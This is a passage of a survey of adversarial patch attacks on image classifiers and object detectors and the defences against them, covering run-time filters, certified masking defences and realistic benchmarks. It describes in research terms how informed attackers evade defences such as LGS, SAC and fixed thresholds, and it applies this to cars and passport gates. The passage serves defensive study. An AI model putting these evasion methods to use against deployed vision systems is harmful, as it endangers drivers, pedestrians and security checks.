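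A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) shows that adding noise to the whole image and having the model remove it does not work as a defence against patches, because a little noise leaves the patch in place and a lot destroys the structure of the rest of the picture.

*DIFFender* (2023), the original version of that work, first uses the diffusion model to find the patch. The model restores ordinary parts of a noisy image differently from adversarial ones, so comparing the results shows where the patch is. The same model then repaints only the patch, guided by a text prompt. The developer tunes the prompts to the task instead of retraining the diffusion model. Tuning requires some examples but far less computation than training such a model.

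*Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (2022) instead leaves the patch where it is. The defence, UDF, surrounds every image with a border that counteracts the patch's effect on the detector. The developer computes the border by alternating between improving patches that hide people and improving the border so that the detector finds those people again.

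This is adversarial training that adjusts the border's pixels instead of the detector's weights. It still needs a supply of new attacks, but the same border is used for every image, and adding it at run time takes almost no computation.

### Processing time

Zheng and colleagues compared nine run-time defences on 11 detectors, using patches they had optimised against the undefended detectors. The table covers those of the nine that are described above. The scores are AP50 for people, averaged over the detectors.

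| Defence | Attack examples needed for its own training | Time per image | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.7% |
| SAC | Yes, for the segmenter | 0.04 s | 60.9% |
| Ad-YOLO | Yes | 0.06 s | 63.1% |
| NAPGuard | Yes, for the patch detector | 0.46 s | 75.9% |
| LGS | No | 0.83 s | 71.6% |
| Jedi | Only patch shapes | 3.4 s | 58.9% |
| DIFFender | Some, for tuning prompts | 12.2 s | 56.2% |
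| PAD | No | 32.1 s | 76.1% |

NutNet scored highest, at 76.5%. It uses a generative model to find regions that don't look like natural images, and takes only 0.07 seconds. FNC wasn't in the comparison, but Yu and colleagues report that it adds about 5% more computation.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 60 centimetres while SAC processes one image, 47 metres while Jedi does and nearly 450 metres while PAD does. The slower methods could still be useful for checking stored footage or a photo at a passport gate. Some of these times are probably long because the code is unoptimised (Jedi's official version is in Matlab), but PAD would have to run about a thousand times faster to keep up with a camera recording 30 frames a second.

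A filter reduces the training needed, but it adds work to every image for as long as the system is in use, whereas a model hardened by adversarial training runs as fast as before.

### Attackers who know the defence

The main objection to run-time defences is that an attacker who knows which feature a defence looks for can make a pattern without it. LGS is the clearest example. Naseer and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew about it and reported an attack success rate of 18%, compared with 88% for an undefended classifier. When Yu and colleagues tested it against such an attacker three years later, a ResNet-50 classifier defended by LGS had an accuracy of 1.0% or less.

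The difference seems to come mostly from how the attacker computed the gradient. Naseer and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the image through the defence but ignores the defence when computing the gradient. BPDA is intended for defences that have no usable gradient. LGS is mostly ordinary arithmetic, so Yu and colleagues computed its gradient directly and used it to find changes to the patch that wouldn't trigger the smoothing. Their patches were also larger, at 5% of the image instead of 2%, which helped the attacker. But each patch had to work on any image and in any position, while Naseer and colleagues optimised each of theirs for one image and one position.

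Jedi answers the objection better. When Tarchoun and colleagues repeatedly removed colours from a patch to lower its entropy, its success rate fell from 64% to 8%. If a patch needs high entropy to work, an attacker can't lower the entropy to avoid detection without also making the patch ineffective.

However, their search was crude. It picked colours at random and replaced each with the most similar one left in the patch, so a better search might find a stronger patch at the same entropy. Eykholt and colleagues fooled a classifier with stickers that were only black and white, so their entropy before printing was at most 1 bit. That classifier was undefended and much simpler than the networks Jedi protects, but the attack casts doubt on the idea that every physical attack needs high entropy.

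Tests on naturalistic patches give run-time defences some support. Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds, and SAC made practically no difference against either. But both patches were weak even without a defence, leaving AP50 above 71%, compared with 34% for the ordinary AdvPatch. Zheng and colleagues concluded that defences miss naturalistic patches because they look unlike the patches the defences were trained on. The usual explanation is that naturalistic patches contain less fine detail, but they found little difference in fine detail between naturalistic and ordinary patches. Retraining on a more varied set supports their conclusion, as it raised NAPGuard's AP50 against one of the two kinds from 71.4% to 85.7%.

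In Zheng and colleagues' own tests with informed attackers, SAC was easy to bypass and PAD held up well. They attribute PAD's resistance to the complexity of SAM, which makes gradients hard to compute, and DIFFender's partial resistance to the randomness of diffusion. Neither explanation is very reassuring, because an attacker can average over random outcomes, as in expectation over transformation, and can attack without gradients by submitting many queries. PAD takes 32 seconds per image, and this slowness may be part of its protection.

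Fixed thresholds are another weakness, because an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it. *Saliuitl* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier defences, including Jedi and PAD. *SpaNN* (2025) examines the image at a range of thresholds instead. *SpaNN* also describes a version of Jedi that only raises an alarm. It runs the model on the original image and on the repainted one, and reports an attack if the answers differ. An alarm suits a system that can hand over to a person, but a car still has to identify what is in front of it.

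Defenders reply that a filter doesn't have to stop every attack to be worth having, because it can take few resources to add and can work alongside other protection. Naseer and colleagues proposed a three-stage system in which one component detects suspicious inputs, another cleans them, and an adversarially trained classifier gives the answer. Yu and colleagues tested a combination of this kind on CIFAR-10 by adding FNC to a classifier trained with Wu and colleagues' rectangle method. Under attack, accuracy was 46.9% with rectangle training alone, 54.7% with FNC alone and 68.0% with both.

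### Spectral decomposition

The most successful combination so far is adversarial spectrum defense (ASD), which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026. It uses a wavelet transform to find strong contrast at several scales, then passes the cleaned image to a detector that has already undergone l-infinity adversarial training.

The transform takes a greyscale image in blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block is $a, b$ and the bottom row is $c, d$, it computes three differences and a scaled-up average:

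$$D^h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \quad D^v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \quad D^d = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c), \quad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d)$$

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a block with a left column of 0.9 and a right column of 0.1 gives $D^h = -0.8$ and zero for the other two differences. With columns of 0.55 and 0.45, $D^h$ is only −0.1.

1. Combine the three differences in each block into one contrast value, and smooth the values over neighbouring blocks.
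2. Mark every block with a value above 0.17. The first block in the example would count as suspicious if its neighbours were similar, and the second would not.
3. Repeat the process on the averages $A$, which form an image half as wide and half as high, to find coarser patterns. The averages double in size at each level, so the threshold doubles too.
4. Blur every marked area in the original image and run the detector.
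5. Do this with no levels, one, two and three, and merge the four sets of boxes.

The last step is necessary because the same shirt pattern looks coarse from nearby and fine from a distance. Looking for coarse patterns can also blur away a small, distant person, whom the runs with fewer levels can still detect.

Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on ASD. One followed the gradient through the whole system, another added a penalty for contrast, and the third kept all the pattern's pixels within a range of 0.17, so that the defence would never mark them. On an ordinary detector, the third attack was the most effective and lowered AP50 to 58.8%. On the adversarially trained detector, AP50 stayed at 88% or higher against all three.

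They explain that ASD removes strong contrasts, leaving the attacker with faint changes, and l-infinity training makes the detector robust to those. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, so the case for ASD rests on experiments. The proof shows that a small change to the pixels can produce only small contrast values, but the argument needs the reverse, that small contrast values imply a small change to the pixels. For example, a plain grey sheet held over a plain red shirt has no internal contrast, yet it changes every pixel it covers by a large amount.

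The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN when the attacker knows the defence. AdvTshirt is a patch on a T-shirt and is larger than AdvPatch. The last two columns give results for the clothing patterns used to test PBCAT.

| Detector and defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 37.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, LGS | 24.8% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
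| Ordinary, SAC | 57.7% | 35.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, Jedi | 64.4% | 27.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, APE | 48.0% | 25.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, ASD | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| L-infinity-trained, no defence | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| L-infinity-trained, LGS | 63.3% | 35.4% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| L-infinity-trained, Jedi | 72.0% | 30.2% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| L-infinity-trained, NAPGuard | 82.1% | 36.8% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
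| L-infinity-trained, ASD | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

On an ordinary detector, some of the filters help considerably against patches, but none of them, including ASD, does much against clothing. LGS made the detector easier to fool with AdvPatch. The results may overstate how well the filters other than ASD work, because the attacks on SAC and Jedi used the same kind of gradient shortcut that made LGS look strong in 2018.

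With l-infinity training, ASD more than doubled AP50 against AdvTexture. The combination scored higher than PBCAT against AdvPatch (77.6%) and AdvTexture (60.2%) and slightly lower against AdvCaT (56.4%). The two sets of tests seem comparable, as the l-infinity-trained detector's scores differed by no more than two percentage points between them. Neither part of the system had trained on any patch or garment, which matters for the argument about how much computation adversarial training needs. Zhang and colleagues didn't try ASD with a PBCAT-trained detector, which would be the obvious next step.

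The results on other detectors are less consistent. FCOS with l-infinity training and ASD scored 66.6% against AdvTexture but only 31.8% against AdvCaT. On YOLOv8, ASD averaged 57.8% over the four attacks, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 10 points better than earlier defences. But LGS scored 53.1% on that detector in their results, so the lead is only 4.7 points.

ASD increased the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, mostly because it runs the detector four times. A version that runs the detector once took 23.3 milliseconds but scored 78.9% against AdvPatch, compared with 88.0% for the full version. On clean MS-COCO images, the full version lowered the detector's mean average precision from 0.374 to 0.349.

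### More views, more sensors and rules

Some defences collect several pieces of evidence, so the attacker has to falsify all or most of them at once. These defences don't depend on how the pattern looks.

*A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (Xie, Luo and Lu, 2023) describes a run-time defence that works on a single photo. The system cuts the photo into nine pieces along randomly placed lines, and a network checks each piece for signs of an attack. If any piece looks suspicious, the system rejects the photo. An attacker can't know in advance where the cuts will fall, so the attack pattern has to look harmless however the photo is divided.

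The network has to be trained on examples of attacks, in this case adversarial hats and glasses, but only once. The best version detected every attack that wasn't designed to evade the defence. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier detector that caught 85% of adversarial glasses and wrongly flagged 9.91% of harmless photos. At a gate with 10,000 honest visitors a day, that detector would wrongly stop about 991 of them.

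Embodied active defence uses a moving camera to view the scene from several positions. One network combines the views so far and another chooses where the camera should go next. The attacker's pattern then has to work from every position the camera might take. This helps most when the new view lies outside the range the attacker planned for, as changes of pose did for AdvCaT. Simply moving the camera back can also help. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches and found that a detector's average precision rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. But an attacker who expects a moving camera can average over a wider range of views, although this makes the optimisation longer and harder.

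A fixed camera gets new views when people and cars move. Suppose an adversarial shirt hides its wearer in 80% of frames. If the frames were independent, the detector would have an 89% chance of finding the wearer at least once in ten frames. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the detector tends to miss the same person many times in a row. Acting on a single detection also causes more false alarms, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

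A second type of sensor provides more independent evidence. A laser scanner measures shape, so it registers a person-sized object whatever is printed on the person's shirt. An attacker can target both sensors, however. In their survey, Wei and colleagues list 3D-printed objects and laser beams that fool laser scanners. Researchers have also made infrared patches, which led to a version of DIFFender for infrared cameras. Still, attacking two sensors takes more equipment and skill than printing a sticker.

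Rules about the world can supply evidence without new hardware. KEMLP, which Gürel and colleagues published in 2021, checks a road-sign classifier's output against facts such as "a stop sign is octagonal". Other models detect the relevant features, and the system weighs their outputs against the classifier's.

A simplified calculation shows how this can overturn a wrong answer. Suppose stickers make the classifier favour "speed limit" over "stop" by nine to one. A separate shape detector reports an octagon, which it does for 95% of stop signs and 1% of speed limit signs, so its report favours "stop" by 95 to one. Combining the two gives odds of 95 to nine for "stop", or a probability of about 91%.

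KEMLP's developers tested it against Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack, which leaves the outline of the sign intact. According to Wei and colleagues, those tests were digital only. If the shape detector is also a neural network, an attacker who knows about it can optimise the stickers against both models. Somebody also has to write the rules, which is easy for road signs because the law fixes their shapes, but much harder for people, who can wear almost anything and stand in almost any position.

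## The case for proving robustness to patches

For a given image, the proof behind a certified defence covers every patch up to a stated size. The proof doesn't depend on the patch's pattern, so it holds for a patch that took two days to compute, for one that nobody has thought of yet, and for any change in colour caused by the printer, sunlight or viewing angle. The defender therefore doesn't have to compute attacks to train or test the model.

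Researchers measure these defences by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds. If certified accuracy is 60%, an attacker who knows everything about the defence can cause errors on at most 40% of the images. Accuracy under any particular attack will usually be higher than this guaranteed minimum. Accuracy measured against actual attacks can overstate robustness, because a better attack can lower it, as happened to LGS.

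### Votes from narrow bands

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) classify many small parts of an image separately and label the whole image by a vote among the results.

1. Hide everything except a vertical band 19 pixels wide, and have the classifier name the object from that band alone.
2. Repeat this with the band starting at each of the 224 columns, wrapping round at the edge of the image. This gives 224 votes.
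3. Return the class with the most votes.

A patch can change a band's vote only if it overlaps that band. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps 50 bands, which start anywhere from 18 columns to the left of the patch up to its last column. In general, a patch of width $m$ overlaps at most $m+b-1$ bands of width $b$.

In the worst case, all 50 of those bands had voted for the winner and now vote for the runner-up. The winner loses 50 votes and the runner-up gains 50, so the lead shrinks by 100. The answer is therefore safe if

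$$n_1 > n_2 + 2(m+b-1)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. Suppose a road sign gets 150 votes for "stop" and 40 for "yield". The worst possible patch leaves "stop" ahead by 100 to 90, so the method certifies the image. With 140 votes to 45, the worst case is 90 to 95, and there is no certificate. That doesn't mean the image is vulnerable, because a patch that flips all 50 votes may not exist.

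Ordinary randomized smoothing, which did poorly against stickers in Wu and colleagues' tests, relies on a random sample of altered copies of the image. Here there are only 224 possible bands, so the classifier can try them all and count the votes exactly.

The classifier trains on images with all but one band hidden, which takes far less computation than training on attacks. Levine and Feizi needed about 2.5 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. Chiang and colleagues had published the first certified defence against patches shortly before. It needed 15.4 GPU-hours, and they thought it unlikely to work on ImageNet.

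The early scores were modest. Against patches 5 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 57.6% and clean accuracy was 83.8%. Against patches 42 pixels wide on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and a narrow strip of a photo often shows too little to tell them apart.

### Masking the image twice

*PatchCleanser* uses a method called double masking, which hides a small part of the image and keeps the rest. Its 36 square masks are arranged in a 6 by 6 grid and are large enough that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start about 33 pixels apart. For example, a patch that runs from pixel 40 to 71 lies inside the second mask, which runs from 33 to 96.

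1. Classify the image 36 times, once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they don't, take a mask whose answer differs from the majority. Leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask.
3. If every answer in this second round matches the first mask's answer, return it. Otherwise, try the next mask that disagreed with the majority.
4. If no mask passes, return the majority answer.

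Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a stop sign "yield". Most of the masks leave part of the patch showing, and the answer stays "yield". One mask covers the patch completely, and the answer becomes "stop". Adding a second mask to that image hides only part of a clean sign, so the answer remains "stop" and the method returns it. If the patch also produced "speed limit" under some other mask, one of the second masks would cover the patch and change the answer to "stop". Because the answers would then differ, the method would reject "speed limit".

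This argument holds for every possible patch, provided the classifier gives the right answer on the clean image under every pair of masks. There are 666 cases to check, including the 36 in which both masks are in the same place. Anyone with a labelled test image can run the check, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass.

The best version, built on a vision transformer, had a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, less than one percentage point below that of the same classifier without a defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method.

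### Receptive fields and speed

The main practical objection is the number of passes through the model. *PatchCleanser* took 672 milliseconds per image in its most accurate setting, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a method that needs only a single pass. The method relies on the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect one of the network's internal features. In ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels square, larger than the whole image, so even a small patch can influence most of the features.

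PatchGuard uses a network with much smaller receptive fields, for example 17 pixels square. If neighbouring fields are 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 36 of the 676 features, six across and six down. Those 36 features need abnormally large values to change the answer. PatchGuard looks for a cluster of such values and removes it. An attacker can keep the values small enough to avoid removal, but then they have little effect on the result.

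Because each feature depends on only a tiny piece of the image, the classifier is less accurate. PatchGuard's 26.0% certified accuracy came with a clean accuracy of about 55%.

Vision transformers have improved both accuracy and speed. A vision transformer divides the image into square tiles, often 16 pixels wide, and, unlike a convolutional network, can skip any tile that is completely hidden. In de-randomized smoothing, a visible 19-pixel band usually touches only two of the 14 columns of tiles, so the transformer can skip about six sevenths of the image.

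Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, timed the voting on batches of 1,024 ImageNet images. It took 149.5 seconds per batch with ResNet-50 and 31.5 seconds with ViT-B, a larger transformer. Using only every tenth band cut the ViT-B time to 3.2 seconds. An undefended ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds, so the slowdown fell from more than 200 times to about five. Certified accuracy for a 2% patch doubled from 18.3% to 36.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 51.5% to 68.3%. Training their largest model took only about two days on one graphics card.

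*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines small receptive fields with double masking. The early layers of its network have small receptive fields and process the image once. The method then masks the resulting features instead of the image, so only the later layers run many times. Moving the split between the early and later layers towards the end of the network makes the defence faster but less accurate.

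The table gives their comparison on ImageNet for one square patch covering 2% of the image. They measured the speeds on a workstation graphics card.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| De-randomized smoothing, 2020 | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| PatchGuard, 2020 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| Smoothed vision transformer, 2021, fastest version | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
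| PatchCleanser, 2021, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, 2021, faster version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, 2023, dividing line three layers from the end | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, 2023, dividing line at the end | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE runs almost as fast as a model with no defence, so a certificate no longer has to slow a classifier down much. Defences with the highest certified accuracy are still slow. PatchCleanser certifies 17 percentage points more of the images than the fastest PatchCURE, but takes 90 times as long. To reduce the delay, PatchCleanser's developers suggest checking only some frames of a video, or running the masked copies in parallel on several graphics cards.

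### Results from 2025 and 2026

For ImageNet classifiers, certified accuracy has risen only slightly since 2021. The main improvement came from training classifiers to cope better with masks, as in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* that this method reached a certified accuracy of 64.9% for a patch covering 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 82.4%.

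Lyu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 75.5%, for their own method, CertMask, but their proof doesn't seem to support it. CertMask places its masks so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the classifier's answers differ from mask to mask, CertMask returns the class that appears exactly six times. The theorems prove that six masks will cover the patch, but not that the vote will give the right answer. An attacker might make the classifier give the same wrong answer for exactly six of the other masks, which would leave two classes with six votes each.

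Lyu and colleagues also present CertMask as much faster because it uses only one round of masking. However, their formula gives 1,176 masks for a 2% patch, more than the 666 mask pairs in PatchCleanser's check.

The largest recent gain is on road signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, certified accuracy was only 4.8%. The small symbol in the middle of a sign often determines its class, and a single mask can hide it. In a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% with a mask near the edge of the image and 50% to 59% with one over the centre. None of the 651 speed limit signs passed the certification check.

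To fix this, they trained on images covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, with extra masks over the centre. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The training used no adversarial patches. Some signs will probably remain impossible to certify, because training cannot recover a digit that the masks hide completely.

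Saxena and colleagues also tested digital patches computed against the undefended classifiers. PatchCleanser slightly lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's score, from 76.6% to 74.6%. With the new training, the defended classifier scored 85.7%.

All these certificates start from a clean test image with a known label. They show how often a deployed system should resist an attack, provided the images it meets resemble the test set, but not whether a car has read the sign ahead correctly. The car could run the mask check on the live image and accept the label if every masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked image. But a successfully attacked image would never get a certificate this way, even when PatchCleanser had recovered the right label, because covering the patch changes the label.

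*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying up to four masks at once and using different tests for clean and patched images. Its certified accuracy on patched ImageNet images was 35.1%, while PatchCURE certified none. The patches were 16 pixels wide and covered only about 0.5% of a 224-pixel-wide image, so such guarantees are still at an early stage.

### Certified alarms

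Certified detection guarantees only that a patch can't change the answer without setting off an alarm. Minority Reports, an early method of this kind, classifies the image under each mask and raises an alarm if any two answers differ. A patch that changes the answer will always cause a difference, as long as the classifier is right on the clean image under each mask, applied one at a time. This condition is easier to satisfy than PatchCleanser's, which applies to pairs of masks, so more images qualify for the guarantee.

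In Xiang, Wu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, Minority Reports had a certified accuracy of 74.3% against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13 percentage points more than PatchCleanser. But its clean accuracy was also only 74.3%, because a false alarm on a harmless image counts as an error. A version of PatchCURE that raises alarms scored 64.7% on both measures while processing 197 images per second.

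*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to some images that the classifier gets wrong or for which it gives different answers under different masks. Earlier methods could not certify these images.

An attacker can still set off alarms by putting up a conspicuous patch. At a passport gate, an alarm would send the traveller to an officer. A driverless car has nobody on hand to check the alarm, so an attacker could stop the car this way without fooling the classifier.

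### Object detectors

Proofs for object detectors are much less developed. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first detector defence with a proof against patches that hide objects. It uses a robust image classifier to help check the detector's output. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) went further with a masking method that works without prior knowledge of the patch's size, shape or position. Its procedure determines which objects the detector will find whatever the attacker does within the stated limits.

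No newer certified detector seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025), certifies classifiers that list every type of object in a picture. It treats each type as a separate yes-or-no question, so it can use an existing certified classifier such as PatchCleanser for each. It can guarantee that a street scene contains a person, but not where the person is.

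Small objects in street scenes are part of the difficulty. A pedestrian 60 pixels tall and 25 wide fits under one of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks, so a mask that covers the patch can also hide the pedestrian.

### What the guarantees leave out

Most of the scores above are for one square patch covering about 2% of the image. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide filled the image, the patch would be about 11 centimetres on each side. Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of the image in Wu and colleagues' tests. Because the frames stretch across the face, a rectangular mask has to cover an even larger area to hide them.

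A defender can plan for larger patches, but certified accuracy falls. *PatchCleanser*'s certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, half the width of the image. Underestimating the patch's size is more serious, because the defence may have no mask large enough to cover it. Salman and colleagues point out that a PatchGuard model designed for one patch size has a certified accuracy of 0% for anything larger.

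Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. *PatchCleanser* can defend against any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image by using masks of six different shapes. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against these rectangles, down from 68.2% against a square. Splitting a 2% patch into two separate 1% patches lowered it from 63.2% to 45.8%. Multiple patches are a realistic concern, since Eykholt and colleagues attacked their stop sign with several stickers. Certifying an image against two patches means checking every combination of up to four masks, which would be 66,711 combinations per image if the defender kept all 36 masks.

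These methods can't prove robustness to adversarial clothing. A mask that covers a patterned shirt and trousers also covers most of the person wearing them. Voting has a similar limit. With 224 bands of 19 pixels, even a unanimous vote can't certify an image if the patch is 94 pixels wide or more, because the lead required by the formula would be at least 224 votes. PBCAT and ASD don't prove robustness, but they kept AP50 above 50% against both clothing patterns in attacks on Faster R-CNN.

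The proofs also assume that every pixel outside the patch stays the same. A raised sticker can cast a shadow past its own edge, though a defender can allow for a small shadow by assuming a slightly larger patch. That doesn't cover a very bright sticker, which can make the camera darken the whole picture. Levine and Feizi warn that their method guarantees nothing against attacks other than patches. In their tests, an l-infinity attack reduced the method's accuracy somewhat more than an undefended classifier's.

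Within these limits, certified defences are strong evidence that slow attacks aren't the only reason for the lag. Training a classifier to resist small patches can take hours or a couple of days on one graphics card, and doesn't require computing any attacks. Robustness to clothing and other large textures is hard to prove because the attack leaves too little of the object unchanged.

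## The case that the threat is smaller than attack papers suggest

If physical attacks rarely work outside the conditions they were built for, carmakers and camera operators have little reason to pay for robustness. Defences would then lag mainly because few people want them, and faster training would change little. This doubt is almost as old as the attacks. In 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that stickers made for a classifier didn't fool object detectors. The following year, Eykholt and colleagues published stickers designed to fool detectors.

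### Patches on 14,651 road signs

Tests with printed patches usually involve a few objects, while large digital tests often ignore how light and viewing angle change a patch's appearance. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built *REAP*, a benchmark presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023, to test patches realistically on a large scale. They labelled 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photos from around the world and worked out how a patch would look on each sign.

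1. Trace the sign's outline and find reference points on it, such as its corners.
2. Use these points to calculate how the sign is tilted towards the camera, and distort the patch in the same way.
3. Measure how dark and how light the sign is in the photo, and adjust each pixel $P$ of the patch to match:

$$P_{relit} = \alpha P + \beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel brightness, and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th percentile and $\beta$. On a sign in shade, the two percentiles might be 0.1 and 0.5, in which case a black patch pixel (0) becomes 0.1 and a white one (1) becomes 0.5.

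To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues took 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without printed patches. The typical error in a pixel's brightness was about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The attacker had full access to the detector and computed one patch for each type of sign, using five photos of that type. The table shows the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misread. "Trained" means adversarially trained.

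| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, trained | YOLOF, trained | DINO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 57.7 | 3.6 |

The smallest patch raised an ordinary detector's failure rate on the signs by only 11 to 18 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues concluded that existing attacks fail on most images and that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed.

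That is true of the two smaller sizes, but a pair of large patches defeated the ordinary detectors on at least half of the signs. The pair would cover more than a third of a stop sign 36 inches across. Patches this large would draw attention, as Hingun and colleagues argue, but passers-by might take them for graffiti. They are also about the size that Eykholt and colleagues used against detectors.

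The attacks also did much better on REAP-S, a simpler version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The smallest patch succeeded on 28% to 39% of signs and the pair of large patches on 82% to 86%. Hingun and colleagues had expected the simpler version to favour the defender. The attacks may have done better because the attacker had 50 photos for computing each patch instead of five. If so, the low success rates in the main benchmark are partly due to a weak attacker.

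REAP makes a stronger case against earlier ways of testing. Many researchers had used a drawn sign pasted onto random backgrounds. In such a test, the smallest patch succeeded 73.1% of the time against Faster R-CNN, compared with 39.2% on the real signs of REAP-S. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. When Hingun and colleagues left out the brightness adjustment, the success rate rose by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

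Hingun and colleagues used a simple form of adversarial training that computed a patch for each sign with five PGD steps, starting from the previous epoch's patch, and put it in a random position. The smallest patch had almost no effect on two of the three detectors trained this way. On signs without patches, all three had a mean average precision at least as high as that of the ordinary detectors, although the paper's conclusion mentions a loss of about five percentage points.

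The results for DINO, a transformer-based detector, look suspiciously good. After training, it failed on 9.4% of clean signs but only 1.8% of signs with the smallest patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect overfitting. Because every training patch was on a sign, the detector may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. They also tried a stronger attack on REAP-S, with a separate patch for each sign. This raised the attack's success rate from 5.1% to 16.0% on the trained Faster R-CNN and from 0.1% to 2.7% on DINO. They still wanted more research before fully trusting the defence. If the result holds up, computing time is a minor obstacle to protecting road-sign detectors against small patches, since five steps per patch were enough.

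### Old patterns in new conditions

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) ran a broader comparison in CARLA, a driving simulator. It put the patterns from 23 published attacks onto simulated vehicles, people and road signs. For the main tests, it rendered 7,200 images per attack, using the same weather, distances and camera angles for every attack, and ran 48 detectors on them.

The success rate here is the share of detections an attack removes. If a detector finds 90% of people in ordinary clothes and 72% of the same people in patterned clothes, the success rate is 20%. Most attacks on person detectors had success rates below 20%. Attacks on vehicle detection varied more, with some above 70% and others below 20%. Recent detectors, including several YOLO versions, resisted most of the attacks.

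Lian and colleagues suggest that attacks on vehicle detectors did better than those on person detectors because designers optimised the vehicle attacks in 3D, whereas most attacks on person detectors are flat patches. AdvTexture, which covers a whole garment, was the most effective pattern against person detectors.

The benchmark tested the patterns as published, without recomputing them for each detector, so it shows how well an old, downloaded pattern works on a new system. Attacks computed with a copy of the detector can be far more effective, as AdvTexture was against the undefended detectors in the PBCAT tests.

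Experiments with printed patches have found similar weaknesses. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested a patch meant to suppress every detection in an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects. The patch worked when they turned it by up to 40 degrees around two of its axes, but failed beyond 20 degrees around the third. In very bright light it had no effect, although a digital copy worked at every brightness they tried. They had fixed the camera's exposure by hand, so the attack would probably have worked better against a camera that adjusts its exposure automatically.

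Coloured light caused the largest gap between simulation and reality. Under a coloured lamp, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40. When Schack and colleagues used a small neural network to imitate the lamp's effect digitally as closely as possible, the score was 0.14, which made the patch look much more powerful than it was.

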